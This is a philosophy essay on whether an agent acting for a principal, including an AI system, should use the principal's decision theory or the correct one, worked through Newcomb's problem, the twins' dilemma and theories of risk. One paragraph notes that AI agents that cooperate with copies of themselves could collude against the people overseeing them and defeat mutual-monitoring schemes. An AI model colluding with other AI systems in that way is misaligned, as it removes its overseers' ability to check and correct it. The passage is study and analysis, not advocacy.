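# Is an agent's decision theory its principal's preference, or a matter of rational correctness?

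## Choosing for someone else when theories of rational choice disagree

A decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It selects an option based on what one values and how likely one thinks things are. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over a family of cases in which the leading theories favour different options. They usually pose the question in the first person, as "What should I do, given what I want and believe?" But people and software also choose on behalf of others. A financial adviser invests a client's savings, a lawyer settles a client's case, and a piece of software may book or negotiate for whoever runs it. The *principal* is the person or body being acted for, and the *agent* is the human or AI system that chooses. If the principal accepts one decision theory, the agent accepts another, and the two theories favour different options, the agent has to decide which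 theory to follow, even if agent and principal want exactly the same thing for the principal.

### What a decision theory adds to values and probabilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard but disputed view is that values and beliefs alone settle a choice. The orthodox rule for combining the two is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value ("utility") of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adding up the products, and taking the option with the highest total.

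One gap in this picture concerns risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on everything the rule asks about. Both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre old one. Both put their chance of a table at the new place at 50%, and both are certain of a table at the old one. Nate tries his luck anyway, and Kate goes where she is sure to eat. They differ in *risk attitude*, the weight someone gives to worse and better possible outcomes beyond their values and probabilities. (Some theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, give this attitude its own term in the formula.)

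A second gap is harder to see because it comes from an ambiguity in the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. He needs to compare the probability of passing if he studies with the probability of passing if he doesn't. But one event can make another more probable without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. An act can likewise be evidence for a good outcome without producing it, and in such cases "the probability of the outcome if I act" has two readings.

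Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the first reading: choose the act that, once taken, would lead one to expect the most value. An evidentialist ranks each act *a* by

E[U | a],

the expected utility U conditional on *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the second: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. A causalist ranks each act by

E[U | do(a)].

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting the act to *a* from outside, as an experimenter would. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show that this intervention cuts the link between the act and whatever in the agent led to it. The act is then no longer evidence about what kind of agent this is or what anyone predicted the agent would do, so only its effects count. A person can use either formula with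 the same values and the same beliefs about how the world works.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), as an improvement on the other two. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It therefore treats an accurate prediction of its choice as depending on that choice, even though the prediction came first.

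### A causalist principal and an agent who disagrees

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice on which these theories disagree. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb.

The principal wants only money, and each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last. An agent must choose for her between taking only an opaque box ("one-boxing") and taking both that box and a clear box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now will change what is inside.

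| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By EDT's formula, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

For CDT, let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice doesn't affect the contents, so *q* is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, and whatever the box contains.

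Suppose the principal is a convinced causalist, but her agent is convinced, on the basis of either EDT or FDT, that one-boxing is right. What should the agent do?

The principal and the agent agree about what will happen. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that someone who has just asked for both boxes must believe that she will probably receive only $1,000, whether or not she is a causalist. Causal and evidential decision theorists update in the same way once the act is done. If the agent took both boxes and then offered the principal a bet on whether the opaque one was full, they would settle on the same odds. The principal accepts $900,000 and $101,000 as forecasts of the payoffs from taking one box and both boxes, but denies that she should choose by them.

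So either choice leaves someone with an objection. If the agent takes one box, the principal will probably get a million dollars, but she can still complain that the agent left behind $1,000 of hers that was in plain sight. If the agent takes both, she will probably get $1,000 and have no complaint by her own theory, but the agent will believe it has served her badly.

It matters that the predictor has already acted. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causalist who could bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction would do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. Likewise, a causalist principal could consistently hire a known one-boxer on Monday, watch the predictor fill the box on Tuesday, and want the agent to take both boxes on Wednesday. Oesterheld concludes more generally that the right decision theory for oneself may not be the right one to build into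 an AI system. CDT and EDT would each advise their followers to become followers of a slightly different theory. The question about the two boxes is narrower than whom to hire or what to build. It is what the agent should do when it is already in place, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the principal and agent disagree about what to take.

The case also favors the agent, because followers of its theory tend to leave rich. A different case can reverse this. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The person deciding values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. A causalist smokes. A follower of the standard version of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the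 lesion, although abstaining does nothing for her health. (FDT also recommends smoking, since the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's choice.) If an evidentialist principal has a causalist agent make this choice for her, the principal's theory is now the one that seems likely to sacrifice $1,000 of value for no benefit. Any answer about whose theory should govern should be acceptable in both cases.

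### How often the question comes up

In most choices, the disagreement doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the three theories agree in settings where events correlate with the agent's action exactly when the action causes them. The student's exam is one such setting. Studying correlates with passing because it helps him pass, so both formulas tell him to study. An agent can pay invoices or book trains without finding out which decision theory its principal holds, and Oesterheld thinks the differences between the theories are probably inconsequential in most situations.

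The exceptions arise when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. In some medical cases, such as the smoking lesion, a condition and a behaviour share a cause. Other cases involve people who think alike. Yudkowsky and Soares use a prisoner's dilemma between perfect psychological twins, who choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causalist defects because she gains $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An evidentialist cooperates, and so does a follower of FDT.

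MacDermott and colleagues observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour, whereas others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights. Oesterheld adds that successful software normally has many copies, and that both Newcomb's problem and the twins' dilemma, in which an agent faces a replica of itself, are easy to set up for agents with copyable code. If two companies delegate a negotiation structured like the twins' dilemma to the same program, each copy's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose, and the program's decision theory could make the difference between $1,000 and $1,000,000 for both companies. These arguments are based on how software works and don't include an estimate of how many such dilemmas real systems will face, but they give a reason to expect that AI systems will face more of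 them than human advisers do.

A principal may not always welcome this kind of cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals for keeping AI systems honest by having several of them monitor one another, which rely on the systems not cooperating with each other. Agents whose decision theory leads them to cooperate with their counterparts could collude against the people overseeing them. So a principal can have practical reasons to care which theory her agent follows, apart from her view of the philosophy.

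### Borrowing from the ethics of risk

Philosophers have studied a related question about attitudes to risk. Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, considers a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. The first would certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise would not shorten it. The expected loss from the second is 1.8 years, so someone neutral about risk would choose it. Many people would prefer the first, and Thoma starts from the view that both preferences are rational. A relative or doctor has to choose for the patient. Thoma stipulates that the chooser evaluates the outcomes as the patient does and agrees with her about the probabilities, so the only open question is whose attitude to risk should guide the choice.

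She finds three main answers, which Clatterbuck and colleagues apply to AI agents and their users. The *deferential* answer is that the chooser should adopt the patient's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise a best guess at it. The *required* answer is that the chooser must apply a specific attitude, whatever either of them feels about risk. The *permissive* answer is that the chooser may use any rationally permissible attitude, including the chooser's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer some motivation for each. An assistant that answers a user's e-mails and arranges her meetings represents her badly if it is far bolder or more timid than she is, which supports deference. An external standard, such as a normative theory on which only maximising expected value is rational, would support a requirement. Doctors don't have to order every test that a very anxious patient would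 like, which seems to support the permissive answer.

Thoma also thinks the case for deference is stronger when the agent is a proxy, making a choice the principal would ordinarily make herself, than when, for example, an official sets policy for people who were never going to decide the matter. The agent facing the two boxes is a proxy, because the principal could have made the choice herself.

Most of this still applies if we replace Thoma's "attitude to risk" with "decision theory". The deferential answer becomes the *stance view*, on which a decision theory belongs to the principal and the agent should elicit and follow it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who accepts the stance view takes both boxes for a causalist principal, even if the agent believes that two-boxing is a mistake.

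The required answer becomes the *correctness view*, on which some decision theory is rationally correct and the agent should follow it whatever the principal believes. This is narrower than what Thoma has in mind, because it rests on rationality alone, whereas a required risk attitude can rest on ethics or law. Buchak, for instance, holds that when a person's attitude is unknown, others should choose for her with the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The correctness view also doesn't settle whether the agent should take one box or both, since that depends on which theory is correct. The agent takes one box if it follows EDT or FDT and both if it follows CDT. In the CDT case it agrees with the principal, but not because she is the principal.

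The permissive answer works less well for decision theories than for attitudes to risk. Thoma remarks in a footnote that if only one attitude to risk is rational, then permission to use any rational attitude is permission to use that one, and the permissive answer becomes a form of the required one. Many decision theorists accept that there are several rational attitudes to risk. In the dispute over Newcomb's problem, however, each side tends to think the other is wrong. Causalists typically reply to the one-boxers' winnings that the problem rewards irrationality. If one side is right, the permissive answer permits only the correct theory. It allows a choice between theories only if no single theory is correct, which is itself in dispute.

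On the remaining option, the *reflection view*, the agent should follow the theory that the principal would accept after idealized reflection. Thoma's list has no exact counterpart to this view. It is deferential, but it defers to the principal as they would be after hearing the arguments and thinking them through. Whether the agent should take one box or two depends on whether this particular causalist would still be a causalist after that reflection.

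## The case for taking the principal's decision theory as given

On the stance view, the agent facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes because its principal is a causalist. The best argument for this starts from attitudes to risk. A growing number of decision theorists accept that two people with all the same values and beliefs can rationally make different choices because they differ in their attitudes to risk. If so, two such people may also rationally differ over whether to follow CDT or EDT, and an agent would then have little basis for choosing between the theories except its principal's view.

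### How Nate and Kate can both be rational

Suppose dinner at the fashionable restaurant is worth 3 to both Nate and Kate, dinner at the old one is worth 1, and going hungry is worth 0. A 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while a certain table at the old one has an expected utility of 1. If rational people always maximise expected utility, Kate is making a mistake when she chooses the certain table.

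Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that she needn't be. On Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a gamble is worth at least as much as its worst outcome. The chance of something better adds to that, but how much it adds is up to the person. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one,

REU = u(worse) + r(*p*) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The *risk function* *r* gives the weight this person puts on a chance of size *p*. It starts at *r*(0) = 0, ends at *r*(1) = 1, and never falls as *p* rises. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p* maximises expected utility, as Nate may. Suppose Kate's risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*². She then values the gamble on the new restaurant at 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75. The old restaurant is worth 1 to her, so she goes there. She would do the same with any risk function that gives a 50% chance a weight below one third.

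Gambles with more outcomes work in the same way. Start from the worst outcome, climb to the best, and weight each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, compares a stable job worth 4 with a job at a start-up. The start-up job is worth 1 if the company fails (20%), 4 if it does moderately well (50%), 6 if it does very well (29%) and 7 if it does amazingly well (1%). For someone with r(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth

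1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

so the stable job is clearly better. Someone who maximises expected utility values the start-up at 4.01 and very slightly prefers it. A bolder person with r(*p*) = √*p* values it at 4.88.

One might suspect that Kate simply dislikes gambling, in which case she and Nate don't share values after all. Buchak's reply uses a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No way of assigning utilities to the three sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility. With r(*p*) = *p*², both preferences make sense if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as $1 million, counting nothing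 as zero. So adjusting how much people value money can't do all the work of the risk function. (One can still redescribe the outcomes, so that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million. Buchak thinks that this fails too.)

Buchak says that r measures how Kate goes about getting what she wants when she can't be sure of getting it. Buchak counts this as neither a belief, such as how likely Kate thinks she is to get a table, nor a desire, such as how much she wants one. In the *Precis*, Buchak adds that nobody can reason from values to a choice without settling on some attitude to risk, even if it is the neutral one. Nate has therefore taken a position too. Under the orthodox theory, there is one correct position for everyone, r(*p*) = *p*. Buchak thinks instead that rationality leaves people free to choose their own risk function, much as it leaves them free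 to choose their own ends.

Buchak's claim is disputed, and much of her case for it consists of replies to objections. Her opponents argue, for example, that people with a non-neutral risk function will sometimes accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. She argues that none of these objections succeeds. But she does accept limits, and in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) she separates risk attitudes that are merely coherent from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident is coherent but gives the worst case too much weight. Buchak doesn't think anyone can draw the line precisely, but she thinks the reasonable range is wide.

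If she is right, an assistant that books dinner for Kate needs to know r as well as her restaurant ratings and the odds of getting a table. The neutral setting would be wrong for most people. Clatterbuck and colleagues review experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56–81% of participants, depending on the condition, were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral.

### The same argument for decision theories

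Buchak's subject is risk, but a defender of the stance view can reuse the form of her argument for the dispute between CDT and EDT:

1. A principal and her agent can agree on the value of every outcome and on how the world works, including how likely each outcome is once someone has acted.
2. They can still disagree about whether an act's evidence or its effects should guide the choice, and so choose differently.
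3. Nobody can make such a choice without taking a side, at least implicitly.
4. Rationality permits either side.
5. The agent therefore needs an answer that values, beliefs and rationality don't supply. The principal's own answer is the only one that isn't arbitrary for someone who is acting for her.

The principal and agent in Newcomb's problem fit this description. They want the same thing for the principal and make the same predictions about what will follow from each choice. EDT and CDT multiply the same utilities by different weights. Choosing between these weights is like choosing r, because a person who knows all the probabilities still has to make the choice.

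The choice of decision theory is also separate from the choice of attitude to risk. An evidentialist with Kate's cautious risk function, r(*p*) = *p*², values one-boxing at 0.9² × $1,000,000 = $810,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + 0.1² × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so she still takes one box. A causalist with the same risk function still takes both, because the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the first is full. An agent could therefore know its principal's values, beliefs and attitude to risk exactly and still not know which boxes to take for her.

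Most of the controversy will be about whether rationality permits either side. Few people who have a view on Newcomb's problem would grant it, and risk may turn out to be a poor model for the dispute. But the defender can follow Buchak's example and try to rebut the arguments that only one side is rational. Two-boxers end up poorer, but causalists deny that the winnings show who was rational. One-boxers leave behind $1,000 that was there whatever the predictor did, but evidentialists deny that "whatever the predictor did" is a good way to reason when the act is evidence of what the predictor did. So each argument relies on a standard that the other side has already rejected, and neither catches the other side contradicting itself. (Someone who thinks that there is no fact about which decision theory is correct gets to the same place by another route.)

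Even if the defender wins this point, the last step still needs support. If rationality permits both theories, it seems to permit the agent to use its own. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* shows why permission alone doesn't lead to deference, using the example of a shopper who always picks the left-hand one of two identical heads of lettuce. Rationality permits her habit, but someone who shops for her and picks the right-hand one hasn't wronged her. Newcomb's problem is different in that a great deal of money seems to depend on the choice, but large stakes don't explain why the agent should use the principal's theory. The explanation has to come from what it is to act for someone.

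### Acting for someone else

One explanation is that the choice belongs to the principal. She could have faced the boxes herself and taken both, and nobody would have been entitled to stop her. Respecting her autonomy may require respecting how she pursues her goals as well as the goals themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account on which paternalism means interfering with someone's capacity to set and pursue her ends, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. An agent that takes only one box for a convinced causalist because it expects this to make her rich fits this account closely.

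A related argument concerns companies that supply the same agent to many people. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should act as a proxy for its user or for those who control many such agents at once, such as designers and regulators. One reason to side with the user is the liberal idea that powerful institutions shouldn't impose one view on a question about which reasonable people disagree, which they can avoid by letting users adjust the settings. Thoma has in mind moral trade-offs, such as those a self-driving car might face, but the idea extends to decision theory. Philosophers have been unable to settle their dispute over decision theory since 1969, and a company that built EDT into every copy of its assistant would be choosing a side for its customers, most of whom haven't heard of the dispute.

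Thoma argues, however, that a designer who considers thousands of similar risky choices together should want each agent to be neutral about risk, because the total will almost certainly be higher. Suppose a booking service has ten thousand customers like Kate, whose chances of getting a table are independent of one another. If it sends them all to the new restaurant, it produces about 15,000 units of value. If it sends them all to the old one, it produces 10,000. But about five thousand of the customers sent to the new restaurant would go hungry, and Kate still faces a single gamble. So the argument justifies overriding her only if the service is responsible for the total rather than acting for her.

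The stance view faces a harder case when agents interact with one another. Thoma reports Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's point that if owners of self-driving cars can choose the ethics settings, each may choose a selfish one, even though all of them would prefer that everyone had an altruistic one. The twins' dilemma has the same structure. If two causalists each send out a copy of the same program, set to CDT, they will get $1,000 each, but a compulsory cooperative setting would get them $1,000,000 each. Both could endorse the compulsory setting in advance without giving up CDT, since adopting it would cause the other copy to cooperate as well. So the stance view can allow such a rule if the principals agree to it, but it can't easily justify imposing the rule on a principal who has considered and refused it.

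The principal may also want her agent to represent her. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two models of an AI agent. On the *proxy agent* model, it stands in for its user and should copy her attitude to risk. On the *off-the-shelf tool* model, it is a means to good results, and its developers set its attitude to risk or limit it tightly. Lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients, but doctors and travel agents do not. Other people treat what a representative does as what the client would have done, so a representative who acts differently from the client misleads them. If a causalist's agent negotiates for her and keeps making concessions because they are evidence that the other side will concede too, the other side will get a false impression of her.

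Clatterbuck and colleagues themselves favour the tool model. They worry about reckless users and the difficulty of measuring anyone's attitude to risk, and they point out that people don't usually expect human agents to match their clients' attitudes. But their tool model still leaves the user a good deal of control. They compare it to a menu of investment portfolios, which experts design and the client chooses from according to how much risk she will accept. In one such menu, from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A developer could offer a causal and an evidential agent in the same way, with a plain description of what each would do in Newcomb's problem. This would be a coarser form of the stance view, and it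 would conflict with the correctness view, which would require the developer to withdraw one of the agents.

The remaining argument is about responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that a user can share responsibility for what an AI system does when it acts in a way she can identify with, but may justifiably disown an act that is foreign to her. They also describe someone as answerable for an action when she can give the reasons for it. Suppose the causalist principal manages money for her business partners, and they ask her why her agent left $1,000 in plain sight on the table. She can repeat the agent's reason, that leaving the money was a good sign about the other box, but she can't defend it because she thinks it is a bad reason.

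Thoma gives a similar argument about fairness. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they could not shape and that make sense only from the designer's point of view. She adds that this argument assumes that only the user can plausibly be responsible, which isn't always true. In 2016, for example, Google accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. If the developer has to answer for an agent's choices, the argument from responsibility supports using the developer's decision theory at least as much as the user's.

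### The reckless bet that pays off

Clatterbuck and colleagues test deference to a client's attitude to risk with a case in which ignoring it does her no financial harm. A cautious client discovers that her financial adviser put her retirement savings on an extremely risky bet. She could have lost everything, but the bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than a safer investment would have given her. Has she been deprived of anything she values?

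They think it depends on why she is cautious. She may care about risk for its own sake, perhaps because it distresses her or because being careful is part of how she sees herself. If so, the adviser did deprive her of something, whatever happened to the money. But if she is cautious only because she thinks caution is the best way to have enough money when she retires, she has what she wanted. They conclude that deference follows naturally if people value their risk attitudes for their own sake, and much less clearly if the attitudes are only strategies.

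This creates a problem for the argument from risk to decision theory, because Buchak thinks that risk attitudes are strategies. If Kate's caution is one of her values, her agent should respect it as it respects her taste in food. But then she and Nate never had the same values, so their case doesn't show that anything is missing from a list of values and probabilities. If her caution is a strategy, the parallel with decision theory works, but there is less reason to defer to her. And CDT looks much more like a strategy than a value, since the causalist takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000 and doesn't usually enjoy two-boxing for its own sake.

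*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* challenges anyone who defers to people only because doing so is good for them. If a person's good consists in achieving her ends, an agent that pursues those ends by a reasonable strategy other than her own is already serving her good, and it's hard to see what more she could ask for.

The best reply is that the question about the lucky client is too narrow. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that someone can be wronged without being deprived of anything she values, for example because nobody asked for her consent. They also think worries about paternalism apply even if risk attitudes are only strategies, although a strong enough reason could override those worries. The adviser didn't know the bet would pay off. The client had a complaint while the bet was still open, and it would be strange if a rise in the market removed it.

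Buchak's own example supports this reply, even though she treats risk attitudes as strategies. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain. He is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you don't know how he feels about risk. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle but do nothing for a spasm. Buchak thinks you should use ice. If you use heat, you are open to criticism even if he had a spasm, and even if he would have chosen heat himself. So the criticism is for taking the risk with someone else's shoulder, whatever the result.

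Murray and Buchak (2019) argue in *Risk and Motivation* that a person's values and reasons don't settle how she should trade a good possibility against a bad one, so she has to settle it by an act of will, as she does when she forms an intention. On this account, the client had made a decision about her savings, and the adviser replaced it with his own. A causalist who has thought about Newcomb's problem and resolved to take both boxes has made a decision in the same sense. The shopper's habit with lettuces is different because it never required her to make up her mind.

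Thoma doubts that this is enough. A person may be under rational pressure to stick to her own resolutions, but it doesn't follow that anyone acting for her is under the same pressure. She might be cautious herself but happy for her agent to be more daring. Defenders of the stance view should accept this point. The agent should follow the theory that the principal wants used on her behalf, which may not be the one she uses herself. But what she wants used is still a fact about her, and the client in the example hadn't asked for a daring adviser.

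Newcomb's problem also differs from the lucky bet in a way that helps the causalist principal. The client ended up with more money than the safe investment would have given her. But if the agent takes only the opaque box and brings back $1,000,000, the causalist has $1,000 less than if it had taken both. The agent has to admit this, because the money was already in the box. So she has lost some of what she values, even if CDT is only a strategy for getting it. An evidentialist principal whose agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty has to rely on the reply that the choice was hers to make. She can't complain that she lost money, because taking only the opaque box would have got her nothing.

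### When the agent doesn't know what the principal thinks

All this assumes that the agent knows the principal's theory. Under Buchak's rule for risk, an agent who knows someone's attitude to risk should choose as that person would choose for himself. An agent who doesn't know it should choose as if the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. The acquaintance therefore gets ice, unless a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely, in which case he should get heat. Buchak leaves open whether an agent should follow a known attitude that is unreasonable.

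Buchak defends the cautious default on the grounds that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up fairly well off. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor justification to give someone who is in agony from the heat, while "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a good one to give someone whose spasm you treated with ice. She has since offered a second reason, that choosing for someone under risk is like distributing benefits among that person's possible future selves, and the worst-off of them deserve special concern. Thoma objects in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak needs to explain why this second reason doesn't also require caution when we know that the person likes risk. Andreas Mogensen objects to extending the default to choices that affect future generations. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a single framework for known and unknown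 attitudes to risk, based on the connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among several.

The default for risk attitudes is difficult to transfer to decision theories. Risk attitudes range from cautious to bold, so a default can be set towards the cautious end, but CDT and EDT don't lie on such a scale. Even a cautious evidentialist with Kate's risk function prefers one-boxing, by $810,000 to $11,000, although two-boxing guarantees $1,000. Only someone who cares almost exclusively about the worst case would take both boxes for that guarantee, and Buchak rejects such an extreme attitude as a default. Her underlying test, whether a reasonable person could fault the choice, doesn't help either, because if both theories are reasonable, a reasonable follower of either one could fault the choice the other recommends.

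The case of an agent that doesn't know its principal's decision theory is therefore closer to another of Buchak's examples, in which you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla. She thinks you may choose arbitrarily or go by your own taste, and that it's reasonable to be swayed by what most people like. By the same reasoning, an agent that can't ask may use its own decision theory, or the one that most people in its principal's position would want. If it can ask, it should, provided that people can answer such a question reliably.

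## The case for following the correct decision theory whatever the principal believes

On the correctness view, a principal's opinion does not settle which decision theory her agent should use. Suppose a shopkeeper who is bad at sums hires an accountant. The accountant should add up her takings correctly, even if she would have added them up some other way, because she hired him to find out how much money she has. On this view, a decision theory is like a method of addition. The principal in Newcomb's problem wants money, and if her theory about how to get it is wrong, an agent that copies her theory serves her badly by her own standard.

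A causalist takes both boxes to end up with more money and doesn't usually value two-boxing for its own sake. This fact was awkward for the stance view, but it supports this one. If someone wants a method only for its results, the method can be a bad one, and she then has a reason to want a better one. The principal decides what the agent should try to get for her, but she can be wrong about how to get it.

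Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist. The scientist finds out what a treatment does, but doesn't decide what counts as a disease or a cure. The decision theorist likewise takes people's ultimate aims as given and studies how well different choices, or ways of choosing, achieve them. In an earlier dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene claims that this approach makes rationality objective because it supports predictions. Among people whose beliefs are equally accurate, the rational ones should tend to get more of what they want, whatever that is.

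If an agent's decision theory is a matter of rational correctness, there should be an argument that one side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem is making a mistake, and each side thinks it has such an argument against the other.

### The argument for taking both boxes

One option *dominates* another if its outcome is better whatever the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking only the opaque box, because the agent gets $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent can see this without knowing how good the predictor is.

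Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem from the causalist James Joyce. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He says that on Friday he predicted whether you would accept it, and paid $1,000,000 into your account if he thought you would refuse. If an agent is running this errand for its principal, her balance is already fixed, and refusing the $1,000 won't add to it. A causalist who holds the correctness view therefore thinks the agent should take the money for any principal who wants money, including a convinced evidentialist.

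As the example of the student who decided not to study for his exam shows, a dominance argument works only if the state of the world is independent of the choice. Causalists require that the choice not affect the state, and in Newcomb's problem it doesn't affect what is in the boxes. Evidentialists also require that the choice not be evidence about the state, but in Newcomb's problem it is very strong evidence. So an evidentialist can accept every payoff in the table and still reject the dominance argument.

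A variant of the problem in Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* makes this position seem harder to accept. The agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Once it has looked, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. An evidentialist agent therefore expects that if it looks, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have anticipated this and left the opaque box empty. Looking is worth $101,000 to it and not looking is worth $900,000, so it will pay up to $799,000 of its principal's money not to look. A causalist agent looks and takes both boxes. Wells doesn't treat this as a refutation, since evidentialists who pay a small fee still end up much richer on average than causalists who look.

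### "Why ain'cha rich?"

That difference in wealth is the one-boxers' main argument, which they like to put to causalists as the question "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" A thousand principals who send one-boxing agents will collect about $900 million between them, compared with about $101 million for a thousand who send two-boxing agents. Causalists make the same forecast, so they can't blame the result on bad luck.

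The argument is circular if it simply assumes that rational people maximise expected return, because, as Wells points out, the expected return in these figures is the quantity that EDT maximises. He therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT do better than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's recommendations are better.

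Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), offers a different explanation on behalf of the causalists: "the riches were reserved for the irrational." If a good predictor fills the boxes of people he expects to choose badly, those people will be rich. Two-boxers could not have taken a million dollars, because the predictor had left none for them, and they took all the money there was. One-boxers found a million waiting and left $1,000 behind.

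Wells supports this reply with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually leaves with $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. Blue's wealth doesn't show that he chooses well. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are rich because they have this property, much as Blue is rich because of his eyes. In *Riches and Rationality* (2021), Gallow develops the causalist reply into a rival test, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create, not how much they end up with. That test favors the two-boxing agent, because it adds $1,000 to whatever its principal was going to get.

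In the eye-colour case, Blue already knows the colour of his eyes, so one-boxing tells him nothing new and he should take both boxes even under EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is its best evidence of what the predictor saw. An evidentialist can therefore agree that Blue is foolish to one-box without agreeing that one-boxing is foolish in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis himself reluctantly calls the argument a standoff. He imagines a predictor who changes sides and leaves a million for anyone he expects to make whichever choice EDT condemns. There can't be such a predictor. Once the agent expects a million to go with a choice, EDT recommends that choice, so it isn't the one EDT condemns. Evidentialists therefore never have to expect that being rational, in their sense, will leave them poor in this way, and they can consistently go on treating the winnings as a sign of who is right.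 (Whether either side's argument assumes what it sets out to prove is a question in its own right.)

Wells tries to settle the dispute with a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. After the box is filled, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay, then turns a light on or off. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on.

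To keep the numbers simple, suppose that the predictor is never wrong. Taking the box for free is worth $1,000 on average, and paying for it loses $2,000. But an agent that follows evidential decision theory will want to pay if it sees the light.

| | Average result if the agent pays | Average result if it takes the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | gain of $3,000 | gain of $2,667 |
| Light off | loss of $3,667 | loss of $4,000 |

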